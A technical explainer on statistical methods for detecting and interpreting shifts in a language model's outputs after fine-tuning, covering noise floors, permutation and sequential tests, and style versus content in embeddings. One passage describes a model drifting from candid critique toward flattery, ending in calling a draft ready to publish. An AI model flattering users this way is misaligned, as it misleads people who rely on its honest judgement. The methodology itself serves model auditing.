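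None of these experiments measures distances between embeddings of generated text. *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks* (2024) comes closer by comparing the text that repeated fine-tuning runs produce, but it uses exact matches, edit distance and word overlap. It repeats the training three times on the same data and then three times with different seeds, which helps separate the effect of the seed from other variation in training. Liu and Han's repeat of their retraining experiment does use embeddings. The cosine distance between the two runs was about a hundredth of the movement from round 0. Cosine distance behaves like a squared length, so in terms of length the gap between runs is about a tenth of the movement.

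A claim that a particular round of training changed a model's behaviour requires a distance larger than the one between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Using the distance between two samples from the same checkpoint as the baseline can show that the new checkpoint differs from the old one, which may be all that someone deploying it needs to know, but not that the data or the training method caused the difference, because another run on the same data might have changed the model in a different way.

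A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a round of training always moves the centroid by a vector s, and also by a random vector that depends on the seed, averages zero and has a mean squared length of r². Let D be the distance from the old model to the new one, and B the distance between two new models trained with different seeds, both corrected for sampling noise. Then

E D² = ‖s‖² + r² and E B² = 2r²,

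so ‖s‖² can be estimated as D² − B²/2. If D = 0.06 and B = 0.05, the part that training produces regardless of seed is about 0.048. If B = 0.08, it is only 0.02, and at B = 0.085 nothing is left. The relevant comparison is thus between D and B/√2, and training can have a consistent effect even when two seeds end farther apart than either is from the old model. With only two seeds, the estimate is rough.

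As another control, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same questions. This produced far fewer harmful responses than fine-tuning on the original answers, which suggests that the new content caused most of the harm, rather than the mechanics of training. This kind of control may still change the model systematically, since training on answers sampled at a low temperature reduces variety, as in the earlier stance example.

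### The permutation test

A *permutation test* estimates the noise floor from the two samples themselves. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the "before" texts and the "after" texts.
2. Mix all the texts together and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between these groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the one in step 1. Call this count c.
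5. Calculate the *p-value*, (1 + c)/(1 + B).

If the two models are identical, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real distance is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled distances. A small p-value means such a large distance would be unusual for identical models. The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value can never be zero.

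Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before training and 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after. The means are 0.275 and 0.625, so the centroid shift is 0.35. There are 70 ways to split the eight numbers into two labelled groups of four. Only four of them give a shift of at least 0.35: the original split, the one that swaps 0.4 and 0.5, and the same two with the labels reversed. The exact p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

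The shuffled groups reuse existing texts and embeddings, so the test needs no new answers from either model. It works with any of the distances discussed so far. Any step that uses the labels, such as training a kernel to separate the two samples, has to be repeated for every shuffle, or done beforehand on other texts.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* applies the permutation test to a different statistic. It compares two histograms of cosine similarities, one for pairs of original answers and the other for pairs of an original and a new answer. The paper points out that the test must shuffle the answers, not the similarities. Each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not interchangeable.

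This statistic can miss a loss of variety. Suppose the original model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the new one always answers "yes". Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original and a new answer. Because the two histograms are the same on average, collecting more answers doesn't help, and the test detects the change only about a fifth of the time at the 5% threshold. MMD avoids this problem because it also includes the similarities between pairs of new answers.

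### Several answers to one prompt

Shuffling all the texts freely is valid only if they are independent. Ten answers to one prompt about tax are not independent samples of a model's behaviour, because they are all about tax. Suppose each model gives ten answers to each of 50 prompts, and the variance is 0.4 between prompts and 0.2 within them. The table compares the typical shift between identical models with the shift that free shuffling would produce.

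| Prompts | Actual chance shift | Shift under free shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| The same 50 for both samples | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| A different 50 for each sample | 0.130 | 0.049 |

When both samples use the same prompts, shuffling answers freely across prompts sets the floor too high, so the test can miss real changes. Shuffling answers only within each prompt, as Prompt Detective does, fixes this. When the samples use different prompts, free shuffling sets the floor far too low, and the test will nearly always report a difference between identical models. The tester then has to keep all ten answers to a prompt together and shuffle whole prompts between the samples.

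Even with shared prompts, within-prompt shuffling can overstate the evidence for a claim about prompts in general. Suppose fine-tuning moves the answers to each prompt by 0.1 along some axis, up for some prompts and down for others, averaging zero across all possible prompts. Answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 along this axis. Over many sets of 50 prompts, the average movement has a standard deviation of 0.015, but within-prompt shuffling estimates it as only 0.007. At the 5% threshold, the test would find an average movement in either direction about 37% of the time.

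Within-prompt shuffling correctly shows that the models differ on these 50 prompts. To find out whether answers generally move in one direction, the tester should toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the labels of all its answers. This gives the correct standard deviation, which is 0.015 in this example. Collecting 100 answers per prompt would barely reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 prompts.

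### Detectable and large

A small change can have a low p-value if there are enough samples. Suppose fine-tuning moves the average answer by 0.01 along an axis on which answers have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 independent texts from each model, the movement is 1.6 times its standard error, too little to be significant. With 50,000, the same movement is 16 times its standard error, and the p-value is tiny.

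Raw distances include sampling noise. In one experiment in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, language models answered a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. The "nurse" role gave a distance of 0.24 for both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemma. For GPT-4, the "doctor" role gave a distance of 0.22, which was not significant. The paper treats these distances as effect sizes, but much of a value around 0.2 may be noise.

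An *effect size* should use a unit that does not shrink as the sample grows. In the example above, dividing the movement by the standard deviation of individual answers gives 0.1 at any sample size. Dividing by the standard error instead measures how detectable the change is, and gives 1.6 or 16 depending on the sample size. The distance between models trained with different seeds is also a suitable unit, once the samples are large enough to measure it well. If changing the seed typically moves the average answer by 0.03 along the same axis, a movement of 0.01 is unremarkable.

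Another solution is to state a *tolerance* in advance, the largest distance that would not matter, and test whether the true distance exceeds it. An ordinary permutation test can't do this because it assumes the model labels are interchangeable, which they aren't if the models may differ slightly. One way to choose the tolerance is to measure the distance produced by a familiar change, such as raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.8. This makes the distance easier to interpret, though two changes that produce the same distance may differ greatly in importance.

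### Betting against a tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with a built-in tolerance. The test compares scores for toxicity or translation quality, not embeddings. It is also *sequential*, meaning the tester can check the result after every batch of prompts and stop once there is enough evidence.

The test works like a series of bets that the models differ. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, an automatic scorer gives the old model's answer a score b and the new model's answer a score b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, converts both scores, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

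(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If the true distance is at most ε, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Stopping when it reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the tester looks.

For example, let φ be 0.2 for a harmless answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. Before the division by e^ε, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the new model's answer is toxic, and by 0.6 if only the old model's answer is toxic. If these cases occur on 20% and 5% of prompts respectively, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 72 prompts with no tolerance (ε = 0) and about 255 with ε = 0.03.

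Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original Llama-3-8B in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for more distant checkpoints. When the test compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, after every batch. This gave false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for Llama, compared with one of 24 (4.2%) for their own test. With so few false alarms, the mathematics is a better reason than this experiment to distrust repeated ordinary tests.

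To set a tolerance for toxicity, they measured the distance between Llama-3-8B and the same model with the temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.2, the nucleus threshold lowered from 0.9 to 0.7 and the maximum length raised from 100 to 250 tokens. This gave ε = 0.0038. The test still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as classification and converting code to text. The estimated distance kept rising as the network φ was given more data, so a tolerance measured with one sample size may not suit another.

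The choice of reference change can also make the test miss a large difference. For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance ε to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. With Llama-3-8B, this gave ε = 0.0072, and the test almost always distinguished the model from a better translator within 100 samples. The examples affected Llama-3-70B much more, which raised ε to 0.060. The test then found no significant difference between that model, whose translations scored 0.079 on average without examples, and another that scored 0.123.

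### Halves and mixtures

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) first checked the noise floor directly. They generated 22,000 short texts with each of five older OpenAI models, split each model's texts in half, and compared the halves with a K-S test. The test compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text, rather than embeddings. The five p-values ranged from 0.230 to 0.897, so there were no false alarms. The check is useful but weak, because a test with a 20% false-alarm rate would pass all five comparisons about a third of the time. The texts also came from only 44 prompts, so the check shows little about how the results would vary with new prompts.

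They then mixed texts from two of the models to find the smallest detectable change. The table shows how often the test distinguished two sets of 22,000 texts when the second model's share differed by the given amount.

| Feature | 10% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence embedding, reduced to one number | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

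With 11,000 texts, word count detected a difference of 3% in 97% of cases but never detected a difference of 2%. Embeddings did poorly, but the test reduced each embedding to one number, which discards most of its information, so the result doesn't show that MMD or centroid shift would do badly.

These limits are probably too optimistic for real monitoring. The sudden drops to 0% suggest that the two sets in each pair shared most of their texts. Two independent sets of this size would typically have a gap of about 0.008 between their perplexity distributions by chance, but the sets that differed by 1% had gaps of only 0.003 and 0.004. Someone monitoring a service would have to compare independent samples, which differ more by chance.

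### A detector that uses one token

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that aims to detect any change to a model with as few tokens as possible. It looks only at the first token of each answer, at temperature 0. Most prompts produce the same token every time, but for some, called *border inputs*, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. To find border inputs, B3IT sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different tokens.

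B3IT then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For later checks, it takes three samples from each of five border inputs and calculates the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the tokens' shares. With so few samples, this distance can be large even when the model hasn't changed. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model have a 75% chance of splitting two to one, which gives a distance of 0.17. Otherwise all three match, which gives 0.5. The average is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if a change makes the model return the same token every time. Averaging over several prompts is therefore essential, and Chauvin and colleagues found that five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with 50.

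A model fine-tuned for a single step had a larger distance than the unchanged model 87% of the time. Across all the changes tested, the figure was 90%, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing reached 88% at $67 a year. Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes at eight of 53 commercial endpoints. One change matched a provider's announcement that it had redirected requests for one model to another.

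B3IT can't show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Its prompts are the ones where the model is least stable, so the distance there may be large even when ordinary answers have barely changed. A software update could also break the ties without any change to the weights.

### Testing many rounds

Someone who tests ten training rounds at the 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing changes and the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for ten rounds. A permutation test with 99 shuffles cannot reach this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.01. At least 199 shuffles are necessary, and several thousand would give a more stable result.

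The correction also has to cover every distance and encoder that the tester tries. Five distances, two encoders and ten rounds make 100 tests, each with a threshold of 0.0005. If the tester chooses one distance and one encoder in advance, only the ten rounds need correction. When Dima and colleagues combined all their features with a Bonferroni correction, they could no longer detect the 2% difference that they had usually detected with word count alone.

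*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and loses less power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four rounds have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two rounds are significant. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, which uses a threshold of 0.0125 for all four.

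Both corrections remain valid when the tests are related, as they are when every round is compared with the same sample from round 0. But if that sample is unusual, several rounds may appear to have changed in the same direction. Drawing a second sample from round 0 and repeating the comparisons would reveal this.

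## Whether the distance reflects style or meaning

A distance above the noise floor shows that a model's texts have changed, but starting to use bullet points can produce the same distance as starting to give different advice. The encoder records both kinds of change in a single vector. *Surface style* is how a text is written, including its length, formatting, punctuation, register (such as formal or chatty) and word choice. *Semantic content* is the text's topic, claims, advice and stance.

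### Four hard cases

Suppose a model used to write its advice about a medicine as a paragraph and now puts the same advice in bullets. This is mostly a change of style, but lists tend to lose connecting words. "Take it with food, unless you also take iron tablets" may become two bullets, "take with food" and "avoid iron tablets", which turns the exception into a separate instruction.

Inserting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its style, as when "It is safe to take this with alcohol" becomes "It is not safe to take this with alcohol."

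Hedging is harder to classify as style or meaning. "This mole is probably harmless" differs by one word from "This mole is harmless", but it gives the reader a reason to see a doctor. But if a model puts "generally" into every answer, the word soon conveys very little.

A warmer tone can turn into flattery by small steps. A model that once wrote "The second paragraph repeats the first" might start by thanking the user for sharing the draft before saying the same thing. Later it might call the draft lovely and suggest a light trim of the second paragraph, and eventually it might say the draft is ready to publish. The thanks only add courtesy, the last answer changes the judgement of the draft, and the suggested trim is somewhere in between.

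One possible rule is that two answers differ in meaning if believing one would leave a reader with different beliefs or plans than believing the other. Under this rule, the inserted "not" changes the meaning and the thanks changes only the style. But tone also affects whether people believe an answer, so a study of how readily people follow a model's advice would have to measure confident wording too. The line between style and meaning depends on the behaviour being studied, as the table shows for three kinds of study.

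| Change to the answers | Medical accuracy | Flattery | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose becomes bullets | Ignore | Ignore | Measure |
| "Not" reverses the advice | Measure | Ignore | Ignore |
| More hedging | Measure | Measure if it softens criticism | Measure |
| More praise | Ignore | Measure | Ignore |

Researchers also draw the line between style and content in different places. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark for style encoders, leave out counts of names when they test for linguistic features, because such counts may reflect what a text is about. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), a study of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, treats the density of names as part of an author's style. For Proust and Yourcenar, it was the feature most strongly correlated with the spread of the embeddings. If names are regarded as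 content, the same result would suggest that the encoders respond to subject matter. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that style and content might not be fully separable.

### Deleting, cutting and shuffling words

Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that deleting articles such as "the" barely affects cluster-based scores. They took 5,000 human-written web texts, kept half as a reference and edited the other half in one way at a time. They then clustered the texts' GPT-2 XL embeddings and calculated MAUVE's area and several other divergences between the two halves. Because the 2022 experiment used GPT-2 XL, the finding may not hold for current encoders.

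| Edit | Effect on the cluster-based scores |
|---|---|
| Delete every "a", "an" and "the" | Almost none |
| Cut each text to a third of its length | Larger than deleting articles |
| Exchange the first halves of texts at random | Noticeable |
| Delete all stopwords (common words such as "that" and "so") | Very large |
| Shuffle all the words in each text | Very large |

All the divergences ranked the edits in the same order, and under all of them human text with its articles removed was closer to ordinary human writing than GPT-2 XL's text was. If a fine-tuned model stopped using articles, readers would notice at once, but these scores would hardly change.

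Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the clusters reflect syntax and coherence more than surface features, but neither syntax nor coherence is the same as meaning. Deleting stopwords had one of the largest effects, even though a text without them usually still has a recognisable subject. Deleting them can also change the meaning, because the stopword list includes "not". For example, "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" becomes "mix bleach ammonia", which changes both the grammar and the advice.

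A change in function words could therefore produce a large distance even if the topic stays the same. The drop in function words in Liu and Han's retraining experiment resembles deleting some of the stopwords. They used different encoders, so the GPT-2 result only suggests that losing function words could account for some of the movement they measured.

Pimentel and colleagues also tested whether a text's cluster predicts its sentiment, author or topic. They used Yelp reviews for sentiment, news articles by 46 authors for authorship, and posts from 20 online newsgroups for topic. They labelled each cluster with the most common category among its training texts, then predicted that category for new texts in the cluster.

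Clusters learned on general web text predicted sentiment when there were enough of them, but they predicted author and topic poorly. Clusters learned on the news articles or the newsgroup posts predicted author and topic, so the embeddings contained this information, but k-means had grouped the general web text by other features. Cluster membership explained only about 20% of the variation in the proportion of stopwords or punctuation in a text, even with larger encoders and many clusters.

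MAUVE finds new clusters for each pair of samples, so this result may not apply when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed the subjects the model writes about, k-means might well separate the answers by subject. Reading a few texts from the clusters whose shares changed most would help show what the texts in each cluster have in common.

### Length, and how to match it

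Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, present a set of German email counselling conversations that can stand in for real ones, which are confidential. They compared it with 587 real messages, using MAUVE with an 8-billion-parameter language model as the encoder. Random halves of the real messages scored 0.940 on average, but short and long halves, split at the median length, scored 0.060. Real and role-played messages scored 0.195, so by this measure short and long real messages differed more from each other than real messages did from role-played ones.

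Length may not explain the whole difference, because the split doesn't control for content. A client's first message may describe a problem in detail, while a later one only says thanks. The encoder's context limit may also have contributed. Steigerwald and colleagues cut texts at 512 tokens and used the last token's hidden state, which comes from the sign-off in a short message but may come from mid-sentence in a long one.

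An encoder can be very sensitive to length even when length doesn't explain a particular distance. The role-played messages were much shorter than the real ones, with client messages averaging 139 words compared with 345. When Steigerwald and colleagues sampled real messages to match the distribution of lengths in the role-played ones, the score hardly changed, from 0.195 to 0.196. They attribute the remaining difference to the register of the role-play and to the case descriptions that several role-players shared. Register is style and the case descriptions are content, so ruling out length did not show whether style or content was responsible.

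Matching on length can also create new imbalances. In the role-play, counsellors wrote about twice as much as clients (274 and 139 words), while in the real data they wrote about the same amount (356 and 345). A short role-played message is therefore more likely than a short real one to come from a client. Matching separately for clients and counsellors would avoid this.

When comparing two versions of a model, it makes sense to match answer lengths within each prompt. Otherwise, if the old model wrote long answers only to hard questions and the new one writes long answers to everything, the two models' long answers will differ in subject. This matching requires several answers to each prompt, and it fails if the new model's shortest answer is longer than the old model's longest.

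Matching answers on length can also remove the change being measured. Suppose 10% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones include a safety warning, and in both samples the answers with warnings are long and the rest are short. Matching then gives both samples the same share of warnings, so the distance is zero even though warnings have become six times as common. Reporting the distance with and without matching would reveal this problem.

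Formatting is easier to control, because a short script can remove bullets, headings and bold type from both samples before embedding. If the distance then drops sharply, formatting accounted for much of it. A smaller drop doesn't rule out a large effect of formatting, because a list stripped of its bullets still consists of fragments.

Steigerwald and colleagues also compared the content of the conversations more directly. They split the messages into short passages and used a classifier to assign each of the counsellors' passages to one of nine categories, such as analysing the problem or offering help. They then compared how often each category occurred using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their even mixture, which runs from 0 to 1 here. The divergence between the full substitute corpus and the real data was 0.0035, and 96% of random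 splits of the real data gave a smaller value.

This difference is detectable, since random splits had a mean of only 0.0016, but it is small, since two English counselling corpora were at least ten times as far from the real data. MAUVE separated the substitute corpus from the real data much more clearly, with a score of 0.560 compared with 0.940 for random halves. The counsellors in the two sets therefore seem to do similar things but write noticeably differently. However, the labels can only show differences between the nine categories, so two counsellors who offer opposite advice would both count as offering help.

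The length result also matters for interpreting their experiment with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 342 counsellors' replies from the substitute corpus. Fine-tuning raised its MAUVE score against real counsellors' replies from 0.214 to 0.742, close to the 0.818 for two sets of real replies. But in a blind comparison, another language model preferred the fine-tuned model's replies to the original's by only 57% to 43%. These results don't contradict each other, because the two measures have different scales. Still, the model may have mainly learned the length and tone of counselling emails.

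### One altered fact and a change of style

Embedding distances may reflect style as well as meaning. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) states that MMD "measures content similarity" because it uses embeddings, and pairs it with a distance between token frequencies. The paper compares a proprietary training method with ordinary fine-tuning, using the best sampling settings for ordinary fine-tuning on each measure. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the new method had a lower MMD (0.025 compared with 0.047) but a slightly higher token distance (0.0042 compared with 0.0040).

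The disagreement suggests that the embeddings captured something that token frequencies missed, but this could still be style. In a separate check, 53% of texts produced by ordinary fine-tuning at temperature 0.7 had three consecutive sentences that started with the same word, compared with 19% for the new method and 17% for human text. Repeated sentence openings are stylistic, and an encoder may well respond to them. Rosmine sells training with this method, which is another reason to test independently what MMD captured.

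In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested how an encoder responds to style and content. A language model rewrote each of about 83,000 short texts in two ways. The first version kept the facts but changed the style, and was usually several times as long as the original. The second kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact or logical relation, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. An encoder whose embeddings depended mainly on facts would place the original closer to the first version.

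The encoder, an 80-million-parameter model called F2LLM-v2, placed the version with an altered fact closer to the original than the stylistic rewrite for 99.58% of the 8,327 test texts. The mean cosine distance from the original was 0.173 for the rewrite and 0.008 for the version with the altered fact, a ratio of about 21. In Euclidean distance between normalized embeddings, the ratio is about 4.6.

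The comparison is uneven because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, while the factual changes often altered a single word. But even among the quarter of rewrites that expanded the text least, the rewrite was less similar to the original than the version with the altered fact was, by an average of 0.119. With this encoder, fine-tuning that made every answer much wordier would produce a far larger distance than fine-tuning that put an error into every answer.

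Adeola then trained the encoder to ignore style, so that the rewrite would be closer to the original text than the version with the altered fact was. After training, the mean similarity to the original was 0.982 for the rewrite and 0.950 for the altered version, which is the right order. But the rewrite was closer for only 29.37% of the texts. Its mean was higher because a minority of texts had large differences in the right direction.

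The training also had drawbacks, and the encoder isn't yet a reliable way to measure content alone. On another dataset, training raised the mean similarity between versions of one text in different styles from 0.79 to 0.96, but lowered the encoder's score for retrieving those versions from a large collection from 99% to 88%. A simple classifier using its embeddings could tell whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral toward another 53% of the time, down from 71%. The encoder also gave lower scores to texts that left facts out, which made it poorly suited to evaluating summaries.

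**Calibrating an encoder.** The same kind of test can help interpret distances from any encoder. A researcher takes a few hundred answers from the old model and makes two versions of each, one that changes only the style and one that changes only the content. After checking the edits by hand, the researcher measures how far each version moves from the original. The edits should resemble changes that fine-tuning might cause. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they tested CHORD by comparing damaged text with harmless paraphrases.

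Suppose that changing one fact in an answer moves it by a cosine distance of 0.01 on average, and reformatting it as bullet points moves it by 0.10. If sampling noise is negligible and answers to the same prompts have moved by 0.03 on average, that is more than one changed fact per answer would cause, so either the style has changed or the content has changed more extensively. But a distance of 0.005 would not show that the answers are still accurate, since half of them could contain a new error.

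The edits can also supply directions for interpreting a centroid shift, like the earlier axis for flattery. A possible approach is to take one direction from the style edits and one from the content edits, then fit the shift to both at once, because the directions may overlap. Suppose the style direction is (1, 0) and the content direction is (0.6, 0.8). A purely stylistic shift of (0.06, 0) has a projection of 0.036 on the content direction, which would look like a change of content. Writing the shift as a weighted sum of the two directions gives weights of 0.06 for style and 0 for content. This only works for the kinds of change in the edits, because a new stylistic habit could point in a direction that neither set covers.

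### Adding a style encoder

Another option is to measure the distance twice, once with an ordinary semantic encoder and once with an encoder trained on style. Many style encoders learn to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. *STEB* compares 40 models and simple statistical methods on 96 datasets in seven languages, covering tasks such as recognising authors and detecting text written by AI.

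| Model | Overall score | Style match despite a shared topic | Predicting linguistic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD (style) | 50.8 | 19.8 | 53.8 |
| StyleDistance (style) | 49.3 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| E5-large-v2 (semantic) | 41.8 | 15.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (semantic) | 34.7 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| Weighted n-gram counts | 41.5 | 13.7 | 55.7 |

The second column of scores measures how often the encoder matches texts by style when one of the candidates has the same topic but an unrelated style. StyleDistance did best of these models but was right less than half the time, and its training data included some of the test datasets.

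The last column shows how well a simple classifier could predict linguistic features of a text from its embedding. Each feature had five equally common levels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 43% and 49% of the time with the two semantic encoders, so their embeddings contain a good deal of information about style. A large distance under a semantic encoder is therefore weak evidence that the content has changed.

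Style encoders also respond to content. One set of tests measured how well they could tell whether two passages had the same author, with a score of 50 corresponding to chance. One encoder, STAR, scored 88.4 on the easiest set, where topic could help, but only 58.3 on the hardest, where it couldn't. CISR, whose training used texts by the same author on different topics, fell less, from 79.4 to 65.6. For separating style from content, an encoder like CISR or StyleDistance seems a better choice than one that is only good at recognising authors.

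The style and semantic distances have different scales, so each needs its own noise floor. If the style distance is eight times its floor and the semantic distance is close to its floor, the change is probably stylistic, provided the semantic encoder can detect the content changes of interest. If both are well above their floors, the change in style may have increased the semantic distance too.

A style-only control, proposed here, could help with that case. The old answers would be rewritten without changing their content until the style encoder placed them about as far from the originals as the new answers are. Suppose the style distance is 0.30 for both sets, but the semantic distance is 0.05 for the rewrites and 0.12 for the new answers. The style change alone would then explain less than half of the new answers' semantic distance. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.12 would give only a rough estimate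 of the content change, because cosine distances don't simply add up. The rewrites should also match the new answers' particular style changes, since shorter sentences and extra exclamation marks could produce the same style distance.

Simple counts are worth reporting alongside the encoders' distances. In *STEB*, weighted counts of n-grams (short sequences of characters or words) scored almost as high overall as E5-large-v2. Changes in length, punctuation, function words and bullet counts are much easier to interpret than a distance.

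### Rewriting both rounds into one style

Instead of measuring style separately, one could try to remove it before embedding. The following procedure is also a proposal:

1. Choose a separate language model as the rewriter and give it a fixed prompt, such as "Restate this answer in short, plain sentences. Keep every claim, condition and expression of doubt."
2. Mix the answers from both rounds and have the rewriter restate each one, without telling it which round the answer came from.
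3. Embed the rewritten answers and calculate the distance.
4. Repeat the procedure with two samples from the old model to find the noise floor, because the rewriter adds random variation of its own.

The rewriter may not produce a single style. In a related test from *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, three language models rewrote 96 accounts of the same bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier that used short sequences of characters recognised the intended author in 66% of the rewrites, compared with 97% of the novelists' own passages and 33% expected from guessing. The rate for rewrites was 76% for Mistral Large, 67% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 56% for GPT-4o.

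Embeddings from the thirteen encoders in the study still weakly reflected stylistic features after rewriting. The study correlated differences in the embeddings' distance from the centre of their group with differences in features such as sentence length and the density of names. The strongest correlation was 0.21 for the original authors and 0.18 for the rewrites. Imitating a famous novelist is harder than writing plain sentences, so a normalising prompt might work better. Even so, the finding is a reason to use one rewriter for both rounds and to check the rewritten text with a style encoder.

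More seriously, the rewriter may erase real differences. If fine-tuning has taught a model a false claim, a capable rewriter may correct it. It may also drop hedges as unnecessary words, or remove the excessive praise that a study of flattery is meant to measure. Rewriting could also bring two sets of answers closer together by changing their content, much as the models' revisions in Abdulhai and colleagues' study shifted different essays in the same direction.

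The rewriter can also add differences, especially if one round needs more rewriting than the other. Suppose the old answers are already plain and the rewriter omits 2% of their claims, while the new answers are long and chatty and it omits 10%. Even if the original answers made the same claims, the rewritten ones would differ in content. A noise floor from two samples of the old model's answers wouldn't reveal this, because both samples would lose about 2% of their claims.

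Making known changes to answers before rewriting them can measure both kinds of error. To test for erasure, one could reverse the advice in 100 answers, rewrite them and count how many still give the reversed advice. If only 70 do, the rewriter has erased an important change from the other 30. To test for added differences, one could make chatty versions of 100 plain answers without changing their claims, rewrite both sets and compare the claims by hand. The chatty versions should be about as long and informal as the new model's answers, because the rewriter may make many more mistakes on text it has to cut in half than on lightly edited text.

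## How the choice of embedding model changes the result

Two people can measure the same answers with different encoders and disagree about how much a model has changed, even if neither has made a mistake. Every encoder discards some of the information in a text, and the change may be in information that only one of the two encoders keeps.

### Embedding can only lose information

Suppose an encoder gives every word a fixed vector and averages these vectors over the text. It then assigns exactly the same embedding to these two answers:

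- "Take the blue pill before the red one."
- "Take the red pill before the blue one."

Before fine-tuning, a model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and otherwise tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Afterwards the three shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.382.

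The encoder merges the first two answers, so the shares of the embeddings go from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%. The divergence between the embedded distributions is only

0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092.

If fine-tuning had simply swapped the shares of the first two answers, the divergence would have been 0.439 over texts and zero over embeddings.

This follows because applying the same function to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, a result called the *data-processing inequality*. The proof uses the same split as for MAUVE's clusters, but groups texts by embedding instead of by cluster. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, note that the inequality holds for all f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and total variation distance. The inequality also applies to each point on MAUVE's curve, so with unlimited samples,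 embedding can raise a MAUVE score but never lower it.

The inequality does not apply to centroid shift, the Fréchet distance or optimal transport, because they depend on the scale of the vectors. But they are also zero when the two distributions of embeddings are the same.

A small distance is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. A distance clearly above the noise floor is much stronger evidence of a change, because no encoder can create a difference between two identical distributions.

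Some encoders may give every text a different vector, so that no information is lost and the divergence over embeddings equals the divergence over texts. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) that, under certain assumptions, a left-to-right language model almost surely gives every text a different last-token vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched large collections of prompts and found no two texts with the same vector.

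In practice this offers little protection. If the two pill answers had embeddings 0.0001 apart, a Gaussian kernel with an ordinary bandwidth would give them a similarity of almost exactly 1, and k-means would put them in the same cluster. A distance computed either way would almost entirely miss the difference, even though the embeddings preserve it. The proof also assumes that the model processes the whole text, which many encoders don't.

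### The case for robustness

In experiments by Pillutla and colleagues, rankings of language models mostly stayed the same when the encoder changed. They computed MAUVE for many combinations of model size and sampling method, switched encoders, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The result suggests that the encoders do not discard very different information, since the rankings should then have changed.

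| Encoders compared | Texts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Grover | News | 0.971 |
| GPT-2 and RoBERTa | Web text | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 and averaged GloVe vectors | Web text | 0.993 |
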